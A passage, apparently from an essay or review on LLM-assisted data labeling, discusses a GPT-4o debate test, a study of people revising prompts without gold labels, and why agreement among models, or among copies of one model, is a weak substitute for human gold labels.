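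In another test, two copies of GPT-4o received the labels that the experts had originally chosen for the 336 disputed remarks and debated each remark for up to ten rounds. The copies reached the experts' eventual decision about half the time. If that decision was always one of the two original labels, picking between them at random would have done about as well.

People also struggle without gold labels. He, Naphade and Huang (2025), in *Prompting in the Dark*, asked 20 people to write instructions for a model that rated the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. Participants looked at the model's labels, revised their instructions and tried again. At the end, they labeled tweets themselves, and the researchers used those labels to measure the model's accuracy. Only nine of the 20 had improved its accuracy after four or more rounds, about as many as we would expect if revisions were equally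 likely to help or hurt. Criteria drift is unlikely to explain this, because participants labeled the tweets last, when their standard should have been closest to their latest instructions.

Agreement among models is a poor substitute for gold labels because models can make the same mistakes. They learn from much of the same text, so they may all label "bless your heart" as a kind remark. A loop that sends people only the comments on which models disagree would then miss the error. In the tutoring experiment, the ten labels with the least disagreement among models had an F1 of only 0.66 against the experts' labels under the early codebook, and the experts' reasons raised it to 0.73.

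Several copies of one model are even less independent. The researchers had models label remarks while imitating one of two experts or nobody. Kappa was about 0.68 to 0.90 between versions of the same model and 0.48 to 0.64 between different models imitating the same expert. CoPE's reworded policies have a similar weakness, because a single model labeled posts under both wordings. Using models from several companies exposes more disagreements, but people still need to label a random sample that includes comments that every model agrees on.
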